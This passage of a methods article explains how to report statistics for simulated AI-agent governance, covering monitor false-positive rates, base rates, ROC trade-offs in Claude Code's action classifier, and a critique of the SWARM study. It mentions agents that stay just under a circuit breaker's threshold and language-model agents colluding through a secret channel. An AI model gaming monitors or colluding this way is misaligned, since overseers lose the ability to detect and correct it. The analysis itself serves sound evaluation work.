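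To test whether the system restricted the right tools, Sharma and colleagues made 200 additional runs with known faults. Each tool that the cascade had affected had a 0.3 probability of receiving a further injected fault. A tool counted as truly affected if it received such a fault, or if bad input from a faulty tool lowered its output quality by at least 15%. Of the tools that the system restricted, 68.3% were truly affected, and the other 31.7% are the paper's false positives. Recall was 91.7%. The paper gives no intervals for these figures. Recall may also be overstated, because the extra faults were placed among tools that the cascade had already reached, where the system was most likely to catch them.

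The paper also reports a separate set of runs that varied the damping factor, with 500 runs per setting. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated by multiplication.

| Damping factor | Tools demoted per fault | Reported "FP rate" | Wrong demotions per fault | Correct demotions per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 36.9% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 37.1% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
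| 0.5 | 0.42 | 31.7% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 25.2% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 19.5% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrong demotions nearly doubles, but the reported rate falls by almost half because correct demotions grow even faster. An actual false-positive rate would divide the wrong demotions by the number of unaffected tools. Each fault leaves 29 other tools, nearly all of them unaffected, so this rate would be roughly 0.2% at a damping factor of 0.1 and 0.4% at 0.9. An operator who chose 0.9 for its lower reported rate would therefore get more wrong restrictions.

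Sharma and colleagues give inconsistent advice about the damping factor for safety-critical services. In one passage they suggest a low value because, they say, it misses fewer cascades, but their table of recommendations gives 0.7 to 0.9. They report recall only at 0.5, so readers can't compare the settings to see which recommendation is right.

Reporting a false discovery rate is fine if it is labelled as one. *GridAnchor* (2026), a study of agents that manage energy systems, uses a standard statistical procedure to keep this rate below a chosen level. It notes that the guarantee assumes independent claims, while claims about the same moment share the same physics, so it also checks the rate empirically.

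### Averaging over runs

Even with an agreed definition, ten runs can yield two different false-positive rates. In another invented data set, the strategy wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless actions (2%) in each of nine runs. The tenth run stops early, after 50 harmless actions, of which the strategy has blocked 20 (40%).

mean of the run rates = (9 × 2% + 40%) / 10 = 5.8%

pooled rate = (9 × 20 + 20) / (9 × 1,000 + 50) = 200 / 9,050 = 2.2%

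The mean of the run rates gives every run the same weight, so it suits an operator who will deploy one system and wants to estimate the share of its harmless actions that the strategy will block. The pooled rate gives every action the same weight, so it suits someone who handles complaints from many deployments and wants to know what share of all harmless actions leads to a complaint.

The pooled rate can be misleading if the blocking itself ended the tenth run, for example because the agents could no longer get anything done. The run in which the strategy did the most damage would then have the least influence on the pooled rate. When the two rates differ this much, a study should report both, along with the rate for each run.

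The interval for each rate should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole runs and recalculates the rate from each draw. Treating the 9,050 actions as independent gives an interval of 1.9% to 2.5% for the pooled rate, which is too narrow for the same reason as when episodes are treated as independent.

| Invented data | Estimate | 95% interval from resampling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the run rates | 5.8% | 2.0% to 13.4% |
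| Pooled rate | 2.2% | 2.0% to 2.8% |

For the pooled rate, each draw needs new totals for blocks and actions, because the number of actions depends on which runs are drawn. Neither interval is very trustworthy, because about 35% of the draws leave out the tenth run and ten runs provide little evidence of how often such a run occurs. The t-interval for the mean of the run rates is worse, at −2.8% to 14.4%.

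Resampling whole groups can widen an interval a great deal. *BioFirewall* (2026) tests a gate that screens biological sequences for hazards. The gate caught 63 of 100 hazardous sequences and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. If the sequences were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be about 53% to 72%. Many of the sequences are close relatives, so the study resampled whole families and got an interval of 45% to 98%.

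The same study points out that a false-positive rate can take only certain values. With 362 harmless sequences, each error adds 0.276 percentage points, so a rate of exactly 1% is impossible. In the run with 50 harmless actions, each error adds two percentage points.

### When harm is rare

The strategy in the first table blocks 90% of harmful actions and only 2% of harmless ones, and still 95.7% of its blocks are wrong. This happens because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. If π is the share of actions that are harmful (the *base rate*), then

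precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all actions that the strategy correctly blocks, and the denominator is the share that it blocks, correctly or not. In the next table, recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 2%, and only the base rate changes.

| Harmful share of actions (invented data) | Correct blocks per 100,000 actions | Wrong blocks per 100,000 actions | Precision |
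|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 91.8% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 47.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

Researchers have good reason to make harm common in a simulation, since they learn little about a strategy from runs in which nothing goes wrong. In SWARM's baseline, two of the five agents are opportunistic or deceptive. But precision measured in such a population will be far higher than in a deployment where nearly all agents behave well.

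Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that the person in charge of security would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

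The problem is still common in work on AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. In the paper's own tests, one detector had a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. About half of those test cases were attacks, which implies a precision of about 80%. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each real one.

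*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same effect in its own results. Its detectors had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. The study calculates that its combined detector's precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

A change in the base rate can also change which system looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studies detectors for AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, a single detector would have a precision of 0.57, compared with 0.13 for a combination of several detectors. This reverses the ranking that the study's main results suggest, because the combination's false-positive rate is 9.4 times the single detector's.

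Since nobody knows the base rate of harmful actions in most future deployments, a simulation study should report recall and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision for several stated base rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict an agent's misconduct, does this with the formula above.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the simulation, which is doubtful. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions included to make the test harder. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. Scripted honest agents are probably closer to the ordinary kind, because they never do unusual things for legitimate reasons. A study should therefore describe its harmless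 cases and give a false-positive rate for each kind.

### One threshold is one point on a curve

Most strategies have an adjustable threshold that sets how strict they are. A stricter threshold usually catches more harm but also blocks more harmless actions, which raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Each setting gives one pair of these rates, and plotting the pairs for all settings gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The curve runs from 0% on both rates, where the strategy blocks nothing, to 100% on both, where it blocks everything.

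Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two such points for a program that decides whether a coding agent may take an action. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked the actions the first had flagged, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Neither point is better in general. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with about 17% of the full system's blocks.

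The miss rates are much less certain than the false-positive rates, which come from 10,000 real actions. There were only 52 unauthorised actions, so 17% means nine misses, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated tests.)

Comparing two strategies at one threshold each can mislead. Suppose strategy A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, while strategy B has 95% and 6%. B catches more harm, but perhaps only because its threshold is stricter. If A would reach a recall of 97% at a false-positive rate of 6%, A is the better strategy at that rate. The researcher can check this by comparing the full curves of recall against false-positive rate, or by adjusting both thresholds until the false-positive rates match and then comparing recall on new seeds. If the curves cross, the better strategy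 depends on how many wrong blocks the operator can accept.

*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) requires equal false-positive rates for any comparison, because a method can look competitive just by raising more false alarms. It accepts a setting only if the rate is between 3% and 7%. That band is rather wide, since a method at 7% raises more than twice as many false alarms as one at 3%.

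If a detector only scores recorded actions, the researcher can trace the curve from one log by varying the threshold afterwards. A governance strategy changes what happens next, so each threshold needs its own runs, preferably with the same seeds. Aiersilan and Savitt tested SWARM's circuit breaker this way at thresholds of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, as well as the 0.20 and 0.35 described earlier.

| Circuit-breaker threshold | Mean toxicity | Mean welfare |
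|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

Researchers who tested only the 0.20 setting might conclude that circuit breakers are useless, since toxicity there is slightly higher than at 0.80 and welfare is about a quarter as high. At 0.35, toxicity is lower than at any other setting, but about a quarter of the welfare is lost. Neither measure shows how often the breaker froze an honest agent, but the simulator could count these freezes.

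### The cost of a wrong block

Choosing a point on the curve requires judging how bad each kind of error is. Some researchers avoid that judgement by using *Youden's J*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* uses J because J does not depend directly on the base rate. J is 0.88 for strategy A and 0.89 for strategy B, so it favours B. But if one action in 1,000 is harmful, then in every 100,000 actions B stops five more harmful ones than A and blocks 3,996 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is at least 800 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Choosing by J amounts to assuming that it is 999 times as bad, which is the ratio of harmless to harmful actions.

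Sharma and colleagues defend their wrong restrictions by arguing that a missed fault on a live network does far more harm than a needless restriction, and that a restricted tool returns to full operation after the next clean evaluation. They may be right about the first point, but they did not measure the harm from either. The second point is hard to reconcile with their default settings, which require 14 days without anomalies for recovery, while each simulated run lasted 72 hours.

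In Claude Code, a wrong block usually costs one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system stops the agent and asks a human, or ends the session if no human is available. If only wrong blocks counted towards the limit of 20, a session would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and after about 235 at 8.5%. (According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent now falls back to manual approvals at the same limits.)

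Freezing an agent can do much more harm than blocking one action, and most of that harm does not appear in the two-by-two table. If a circuit breaker wrongly freezes an honest agent for five of SWARM's epochs, the agent loses 75 steps of work, but the log contains no blocked actions for those steps because the agent attempted none. The same number of wrong freezes also does more harm if they are concentrated on a few agents that many others depend on.

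A simulation can measure these losses directly. The researcher adds matched runs in which every agent is harmless and compares the work completed with and without the strategy. Every block in those runs is a false positive, so the lost work comes from the strategy's mistakes and from any routine measures such as taxes or audits.

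## Comparing governance strategies

In the invented data, the circuit breaker averages 4.0 cascades per run, compared with 6.0 without governance. The breaker has fewer cascades at all ten seeds, but the spreads overlap heavily. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers 1.6 to 6.4 cascades with the breaker and 2.9 to 9.1 without it. The 95% intervals for the two means, 2.3 to 5.7 and 3.8 to 8.2, also overlap. Many readers would conclude from this overlap that the strategies might be equally good.

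### Two intervals for the same difference

Overlapping intervals are a poor guide even when runs are unmatched. Chance rarely pushes one mean far up and the other far down at the same time, so the SE of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two SEs:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two means each have an error bar of ±1.0, the error bar of their difference is ±1.41. Two means that are 1.7 apart therefore differ significantly, even though their error bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists, shown such a case, wrongly called the two methods equivalent.

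If the invented runs were unmatched, the standard error of the difference would be √(9.33/10 + 5.78/10) = 1.23. The t multiplier for two sets of ten runs is 2.10, so the 95% interval is 2.0 ± 2.6, or −0.6 to 4.6. This interval includes zero, so the breaker might have no effect.

However, the runs are matched, so we should first subtract within each seed. The ten differences are 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2. Their mean is again 2.0, but their SD is only 0.82, which gives an SE of 0.26. With ten differences the multiplier is 2.26, and the interval is 1.4 to 2.6.

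The first interval is more than four times as wide because it allows for the breaker having drawn milder seeds than the baseline, which could not have happened in matched runs because both strategies faced the same seeds. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* (Pfister and Janczyk, 2013) shows the same contrast with a made-up psychology experiment. Five pairs of ratings differ by 2.0 on average, and the interval is ±2.40 if the ratings come from different people but ±0.88 if each pair comes from one person. The paper recommends plotting the interval for the difference whenever the difference is what matters.

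If the matching has failed and the runs have no covariance, analysing them as matched would make the interval only about 8% wider. The SE would be about the same under both methods, but the matched analysis uses a larger multiplier.

### How large is the effect?

The absolute effect is two fewer cascades per run, and the relative effect is a reduction of 2.0/6.0, or 33%. A study should give both, because a fall from 0.06 cascades to 0.04 is also a 33% reduction. The relative effect needs its own interval. Dividing the interval for the absolute effect, 1.4 to 2.6, by 6.0 gives 23% to 43%, but this treats the baseline mean as exact. *Fieller's method*, which allows for error in both means and for their correlation, gives 28% to 42%.

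Relative effects can also vary widely between simulated settings. A 15% transaction tax reduced welfare by 15% in one SWARM experiment (from 165.1 to 140.0) and by 27% in another (from 136.15 to 98.74). Percentages may be meaningless for outcomes that can be zero or negative, as SWARM's welfare can.

*Cohen's d* expresses the difference between two means as a number of SDs, which lets researchers compare outcomes measured in different units. For the invented data, the pooled SD of single runs is 2.75, so d is 2.0/2.75 = 0.73. By a convention from psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers divide by the SD of the matched differences instead, which gives 2.45 here, so researchers have to state which SD they used.

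The convention for interpreting Cohen's d comes from studies of people, who vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the experiment. A simulated population varies only as much as its program allows, and when the SD is small, even a small difference gives a large d. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised SWARM's transaction tax from 0 to 30%, mean toxicity rose from 0.2936 to 0.3131. They call the increase marginal, which seems fair for a change of 0.02, but it gives a d of about 2.7. In one of their companion experiments, the reported d was 11.30 and toxicity fell by 34%. The percentage is much easier to interpret.

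In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), language models play a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, and some of them receive a secret channel for colluding. The mean rate at which colluders challenged each other's plays then fell from 0.976 to 0.307. In several of the study's comparisons, the rate afterwards barely varied, so its SD was close to zero and d was inflated. The researchers therefore rely mainly on Cliff's δ, the probability that a random result from one group exceeds a random result from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1, and here it was −0.86.

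In the invented data, if we ignore the matching, the ungoverned run has more cascades in 65 of the 100 possible pairings and fewer in 24, so δ is 0.41. However, δ reaches its maximum as soon as the two groups stop overlapping, so beyond that point it is the same for a small gap as for a huge one. Most governance studies should report the difference in original units first, with d or δ as a supplement.

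### Many comparisons

A 95% interval misses the true difference in 5% of studies. If a researcher makes 15 independent comparisons and none of the strategies really differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For three outcomes in the invented study, it widens the interval for cascades from 1.4–2.6 to 1.2–2.8. The less strict *Holm–Bonferroni* procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

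With few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a statistically significant result impossible. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the results, cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.008 when comparing five runs with five. A Bonferroni correction for fifteen comparisons requires 0.0033, so none could pass even if every governed run were far better than every ungoverned one. With five matched pairs, a test that uses only the signs of the differences cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it cannot reach significance at the 5% level even without a correction.

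A main comparison named in advance needs no correction, but the study should state how many others it made.

### Claiming that there is no difference

Aiersilan and Savitt also report an experiment in which they gave Claude models adversarial instructions. They ran 54 episodes and made 19 comparisons, none of which was significant after Holm–Bonferroni correction. They interpret this as robustness to the instructions, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For any comparison to be significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0026. Even if every comparison had split all 54 episodes into two equal groups, a difference would have needed to be about 1.1 SDs to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. The researchers acknowledge that small samples limited the power of their language-model tests.

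*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim, a simulation of agents sharing a common resource, to compare groups whose members have entirely positive or entirely negative relations. Each condition had five runs. When the relation was influence, GPT-4.1 agents scored 82.2 points higher in the positive groups (95% interval 81.6 to 82.8), while Qwen-3-32B agents scored 21.1 points lower (−52.3 to 15.8). The Qwen interval includes both zero and a 50-point loss, so it isn't evidence that relations have no effect on that model's score.

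(These intervals come from a bootstrap over whole runs and, with so few runs, are probably too narrow.)

To support a claim of no difference, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, they can claim equivalence at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one against each end of the margin. With too few runs, an equivalence test fails to show equivalence, whereas an ordinary significance test is likely to give a result of "no difference".

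### The dispute over p-values

White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, want researchers to stop reporting p-values for this kind of comparison. Their practical objection, which Lofgren and colleagues share, is that enough runs will make any difference significant. Their philosophical objection is that a significance test assesses whether the data are compatible with no difference at all, but the modeller changed the program and so already knows that the two versions differ.

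Their main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its builders ran it 8,000 times with each of three rules for how lobsters hunt. A test comparing the rules gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but the builders judged from the output that the hunting rule hardly mattered. The reported test statistic supports them, because in an ordinary analysis of variance it would mean that the rule explained about 0.6% of the variation between runs.

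White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then measuring the actual difference. They also suspect that peer reviewers contribute to the problem, since one of the team had to argue with a reviewer about leaving p-values out. In *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, Troitzsch similarly argues that the size of an effect in social science simulations is much more important than its existence.

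The practical objection holds for p-values but not for intervals. Suppose the matched differences in the invented data kept their mean of 2.0 and SD of 0.82 while the number of pairs changed. With three pairs, p would be 0.051 and the interval −0.03 to 4.03. With ten pairs, p would be 0.00003 and the interval 1.4 to 2.6. The p-value falls by a factor of well over a thousand although the effect is the same, while the interval narrows around the simulator's true difference. If that difference were only 0.01 cascades, about 72,000 pairs would typically bring p down to 0.001, but the interval would be about 0.004 to 0.016, which would show that the effect was trivial.

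An effect size needs an interval to show the Monte Carlo error. That error may be negligible after 24,000 runs of a reef model, but it is not after five runs of a simulated town of language models, where the cost of each run makes it hard to add thousands more.

The philosophical objection is also weaker than it looks, because knowing the rules does not always tell a modeller which way the result will go. Few people would have guessed that tightening SWARM's circuit breaker from 0.35 to 0.20 would raise toxicity. A changed setting also sometimes has exactly no effect on an outcome, as another SWARM experiment shows below. On balance, though, a governance study loses little by dropping p-values if it gives an interval for every difference it discusses.

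### Necessity and sufficiency

A moderator can't learn from an average difference whether a particular failure would have happened anyway. In the April 2026 workshop paper *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues propose using simulations of online communities to answer such questions with two probabilities. They take the method from research on whether climate change caused particular weather events.

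In a hypothetical study, researchers simulate 1,000 discussion threads with a bot that replies to the first uncivil message and 1,000 without it. Without the bot, 30% of threads escalate to severe harassment, compared with 8% with it. The cause under study is the bot's absence, so the escalation rate is p₁ = 0.30 when the cause is present (no bot) and p₀ = 0.08 when it is not (bot).

The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to threads that escalated without the bot. It is the probability that such a thread would have stayed civil if the bot had been there:

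PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73

The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to threads that stayed civil with the bot. It is the probability that such a thread would have escalated without it:

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24

Out of 1,000 threads, 300 escalate without the bot and 80 with it, so the bot prevents 220 escalations. That is 73% of the 300 threads that escalate without the bot and 24% of the 920 that stay civil with it. Goyal and colleagues suggest PN for moderators investigating an incident and PS for designers deciding whether to deploy the bot widely. Designers would also want the raw reduction of 22 percentage points, which neither probability gives alone.

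The formulas rest on two assumptions. The first, *exogeneity*, is that nothing in the thread influences whether the bot is present. A simulation satisfies this because the researcher decides when the bot is present. The second, *monotonicity*, is that the bot never makes a thread worse. This is more doubtful because some people may find an automated reply patronising. Suppose the bot calms 250 threads and inflames 30 others. The escalation rates are still 30% and 8%, but the true PN is 250/300, or 0.83. Goyal and colleagues note that the formulas give only lower bounds when monotonicity fails.

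Properly matched runs can be more informative, because the researcher can count the threads that the bot calmed and those it inflamed. In the invented data, six runs have five or more cascades without governance. The circuit breaker brings three of them below five and pushes no other run to five or more, so PN is 3/6. Seven runs have fewer than five cascades with the breaker, and three of those had five or more without governance, so PS is 3/7.

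With language-model agents, a thread can also end differently on a second run just because the model generated different words. Running every thread twice without the bot would show how often this happens. If many threads escalate in only one of the two runs, researchers can estimate overall escalation rates but can't tell what caused any one escalation.

Both probabilities depend on how the researcher defines the outcome, so Goyal and colleagues recommend reporting them for several thresholds. In the invented data, PN is 100% when the outcome is defined as ten or more cascades, but 0% when it is defined as harm above 100. Both figures come from seed 9 alone, where the breaker cut the cascades from twelve to nine but left the harm at 150.

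PN and PS also need intervals. With 1,000 threads per condition, the interval for the PN of 0.73 is about 0.66 to 0.79, and with 50 threads it would be about 0.25 to 0.90. Goyal and colleagues also want every such claim to begin with "in simulation", since both probabilities are only as realistic as the simulated escalation rates.

### The SWARM study

The SWARM study claims that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% without improving safety. Mean welfare was 108.50 ± 12.37 under strict governance, 40.2% lower than the baseline mean of 181.38. The 12.37 is a population standard deviation over five seeds, which corresponds to a sample standard deviation of 13.83 and a standard error of 6.19. With a multiplier of 2.78, the 95% confidence interval is about 91 to 126. The baseline mean is far above this interval, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two scenarios differ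 in much more than governance, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap governance caused.

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Size of harm to others (*h*) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
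| Weight of reputation in payoffs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Transaction tax | none | 10% |
| Circuit-breaker threshold | none | 0.35 |
| Audit probability | none | 25% |
| Reputation kept each epoch | 100% | 85% |
| Mean toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Mean welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 |

Only the four rows from the tax to reputation decay are governance rules. The extra opportunist and the adversary, which tries to cause as much harm as possible, probably reduce welfare, while the new payoffs tend to raise it. At a toxicity of 0.300, the average accepted interaction produces a surplus of 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.10 in the baseline and 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.30 under strict governance. The rules themselves could therefore reduce welfare by more or less than 40%. To measure their effect, researchers would need to run the same seven agents with the same payoffs and every rule switched off.

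The claim of equal safety has the same problem, because rules that hold toxicity at 0.300 despite an added adversary may have prevented some harm. Five seeds are also too few to rule out a small difference in toxicity. If the baseline varies about as much as strict governance does, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly ±0.014, which would support equivalence within a margin of 0.02 but not 0.01.

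The other five scenarios also change agents and rules together, and two also change the payoffs. In one, three of the eight agents are "threshold dancers", which try to stay just within the circuit breaker's limit. This scenario had the highest welfare (354.80) and a toxicity of 0.353. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that agents can exploit a fixed threshold. That is plausible, but the freeze threshold is a toxicity of about 0.35 in their discussion and 0.80 in the scenario's settings.

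#### Changing one rule at a time

The study's parameter sweeps are better evidence because they change one setting and hold the others fixed. The tax sweep uses the strict-governance scenario, so welfare at a 10% tax is the same 108.50 ± 12.37. With no tax, it was 136.15 ± 6.11. The tax therefore lowered welfare by 27.65, or 20%, with an unmatched 95% interval of about 12 to 44. Matching runs by seed would probably narrow the interval, but the paper doesn't give results for each seed.

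Part of this cost is an accounting effect, because SWARM's payoff formulas subtract the tax from what agents earn and never return it to anyone. Aiersilan and Savitt call the tax "a pure deadweight loss in this regime", though economists usually exclude tax revenue from deadweight loss because somebody can spend it.

Varying the audit probability had almost no effect on toxicity, which was 0.2985 without audits and 0.2998 when the program audited half of all interactions. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that even rare audits may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties are too low. But they also remark that the scripted agents treat governance as a mere accounting penalty, so a simpler explanation is that the agents don't change their behavior in response to fines.

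The same remark explains the sweep of *externality internalization*. This setting, ρ, is the share of an interaction's expected harm that the program charges to the agents involved. Toxicity was 0.3150 ± 0.0062 at all six values of ρ from 0 to 1, while welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51. (The paper's abstract calls the 262 a baseline, but it is the zero setting of this sweep and not the baseline scenario's 181.38.) As Aiersilan and Savitt say, ρ lowers payoffs without changing the quality of the interactions. The total fall is 329.65, and at every setting in between, the fall is 329.65 × ρ to within 0.01. The program evidently produced the same interactions each time and subtracted a larger charge. The constant toxicity is therefore exact, and it says nothing about how agents that react to charges would behave. (The next section covers results that follow from a simulator's assumptions in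 this way.)

This regularity also makes it possible to reconstruct a matched comparison. If each seed's welfare is W − ρH, where W is its welfare at ρ = 0 and H is its full charge, the published SDs imply that H has an SD of about 20 across seeds. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers welfare by 33 units, with a matched interval of about 30 to 36. An unmatched analysis of the same ten runs gives an interval of 12 to 53.

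#### The authors' own caveats

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Besides the uncalibrated probabilities and the scripted agents, they list simplified rules for accepting interactions, a fixed set of known agent types, and language-model tests kept short by a small budget. They also don't present the welfare collapse as inevitable. In a companion experiment where the system could adapt its threshold for accepting interactions, welfare recovered by 137%. According to the project's web page, SWARM should "separate sandbox wins from deployment reality". They also published their seeds, settings, SD formula and code, which made the calculations above possible.

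The abstract is worded less carefully than the limitations section. A fairer summary would be that welfare was 40% lower than the baseline in a scenario with strict governance, more hostile agents and different payoffs, and that a 10% tax accounted for a loss of about 20% within this scenario.

### A model results table

Some studies combine their outcomes into a single score, which makes strategies easy to rank but hides the weight given to each outcome. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulate a language model that tries to persuade 80 agents to cooperate. They compare an unrestricted model, a simple filter that rejects manipulative messages, and their own system, which adds further checks. Their Ethical Cooperation Score multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a low value on any one lowers the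 whole score.

The scores were 0.741 for their system, 0.733 for the filter and 0.645 without restrictions. This formula gives all four components equal weight. If cooperation counted twice, the scores would be about 0.571, 0.588 and 0.563, and the simple filter would come first. Readers can check this only because de Curtò and de Zarzà publish the components too. (Their ± values are SDs over the last 15 time steps, so they do not show whether a gap of 0.008 would survive a new seed.)

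To add false positives to the invented data, suppose the run for each of the ten seeds contains 1,000 harmless actions, and the circuit breaker wrongly blocks 12, 20, 11, 29, 16, 8, 22, 15, 41 and 26 of them. The breaker then averages 20 false positives per run, with two fewer cascades and five fewer units of harm. If each false positive does more than a quarter of a unit of harm, the breaker does more harm than it prevents. A hospital and a games company might reasonably disagree about how harmful a false positive is, so the table reports the three outcomes separately.

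| Outcome per run (invented data) | n (pairs) | No governance: mean (SD) | No governance: median | Circuit breaker: mean (SD) | Circuit breaker: median | Matched difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades (main outcome) | 10 | 6.0 (3.06) | 5.5 | 4.0 (2.40) | 3.5 | −2.0 (−2.6 to −1.4) |
| False-positive rate | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% (1.0) | 1.8% | +2.0 points (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Harm total | 10 | 30 (46.5) | 13 | 25 (44.3) | 10 | −5.0 (−7.6 to −2.4) |

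*Caption: Invented data from ten matched pairs of runs in one simulated world, using seeds 1 to 10, which the researchers listed beforehand. All runs finished, and the table includes all of them. Differences are circuit breaker minus no governance, calculated within each seed. SDs divide by n − 1. Intervals are 95% t-intervals with a multiplier of 2.26, without correction for multiple outcomes. The researchers chose cascades as the main outcome before the first run; the other two outcomes are secondary. A cascade is a failure that the log traces from one agent to at least one other. The false-positive rate is the share of each run's 1,000 harmless actions that the strategy blocked, which is zero by definition without governance. The harm total is the sum of the simulator's harm scores. It is strongly skewed: seed 9 contributes 53% of all harm without governance and 60% with the circuit breaker.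 The intervals cover Monte Carlo error only.*

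## When the result is built into the simulation

The intervals in the table above cover only Monte Carlo error, which can be a small part of a researcher's uncertainty. Suppose the program behind the invented data contained the instruction "while the circuit breaker is on, cancel each new cascade with probability one third". Ten matched runs would give an estimated reduction of roughly a third, and a hundred thousand would narrow the estimate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The finding would be precise, reproducible and highly significant, but it could be read directly from that instruction without running the simulation.

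Some real simulators come close to this. Prakash and colleagues, for example, set their framework's effectiveness in each month as an input. More often the conclusion follows from a combination of choices that stay the same across seeds, such as how the researchers define harm, which attacks they include and whether the agents can learn.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

A simulated result has two kinds of uncertainty besides Monte Carlo error. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers in the program, such as the one third above. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about its rules. For example, a real breaker might stop small cascades but not large ones, and a single probability of cancelling a cascade would not represent that.

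Changing the seed changes only the chance events, so the spread across seeds measures only Monte Carlo error. Consistency analysis, the comparison of batches of runs described earlier, has the same limit because researchers keep every parameter at its calibrated value. Hamis and colleagues also note that one parameter may stand for many mechanisms in the real system. An audit's "detection probability", for instance, might combine the quality of the logs, the auditor's skill and the agents' efforts to hide, so it may have no single true value to look up.

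Changing the rule that simulated agents follow can affect the result more than changing any numerical setting. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a regulator punishes 240 agents after a delay. When the agents had no memory and reacted only to the current threat of punishment, every run was stable without a delay, but 96% ended in runaway escalation once the delay reached eight steps. Agents with a fixed policy never produced runaway escalation at any delay. Agents that learned from past punishments were partly resilient to delay, but only about 42% of their runs were stable even without one. A researcher who had programmed only one kind of agent would have found a narrow interval around one of these results and no evidence of the others.

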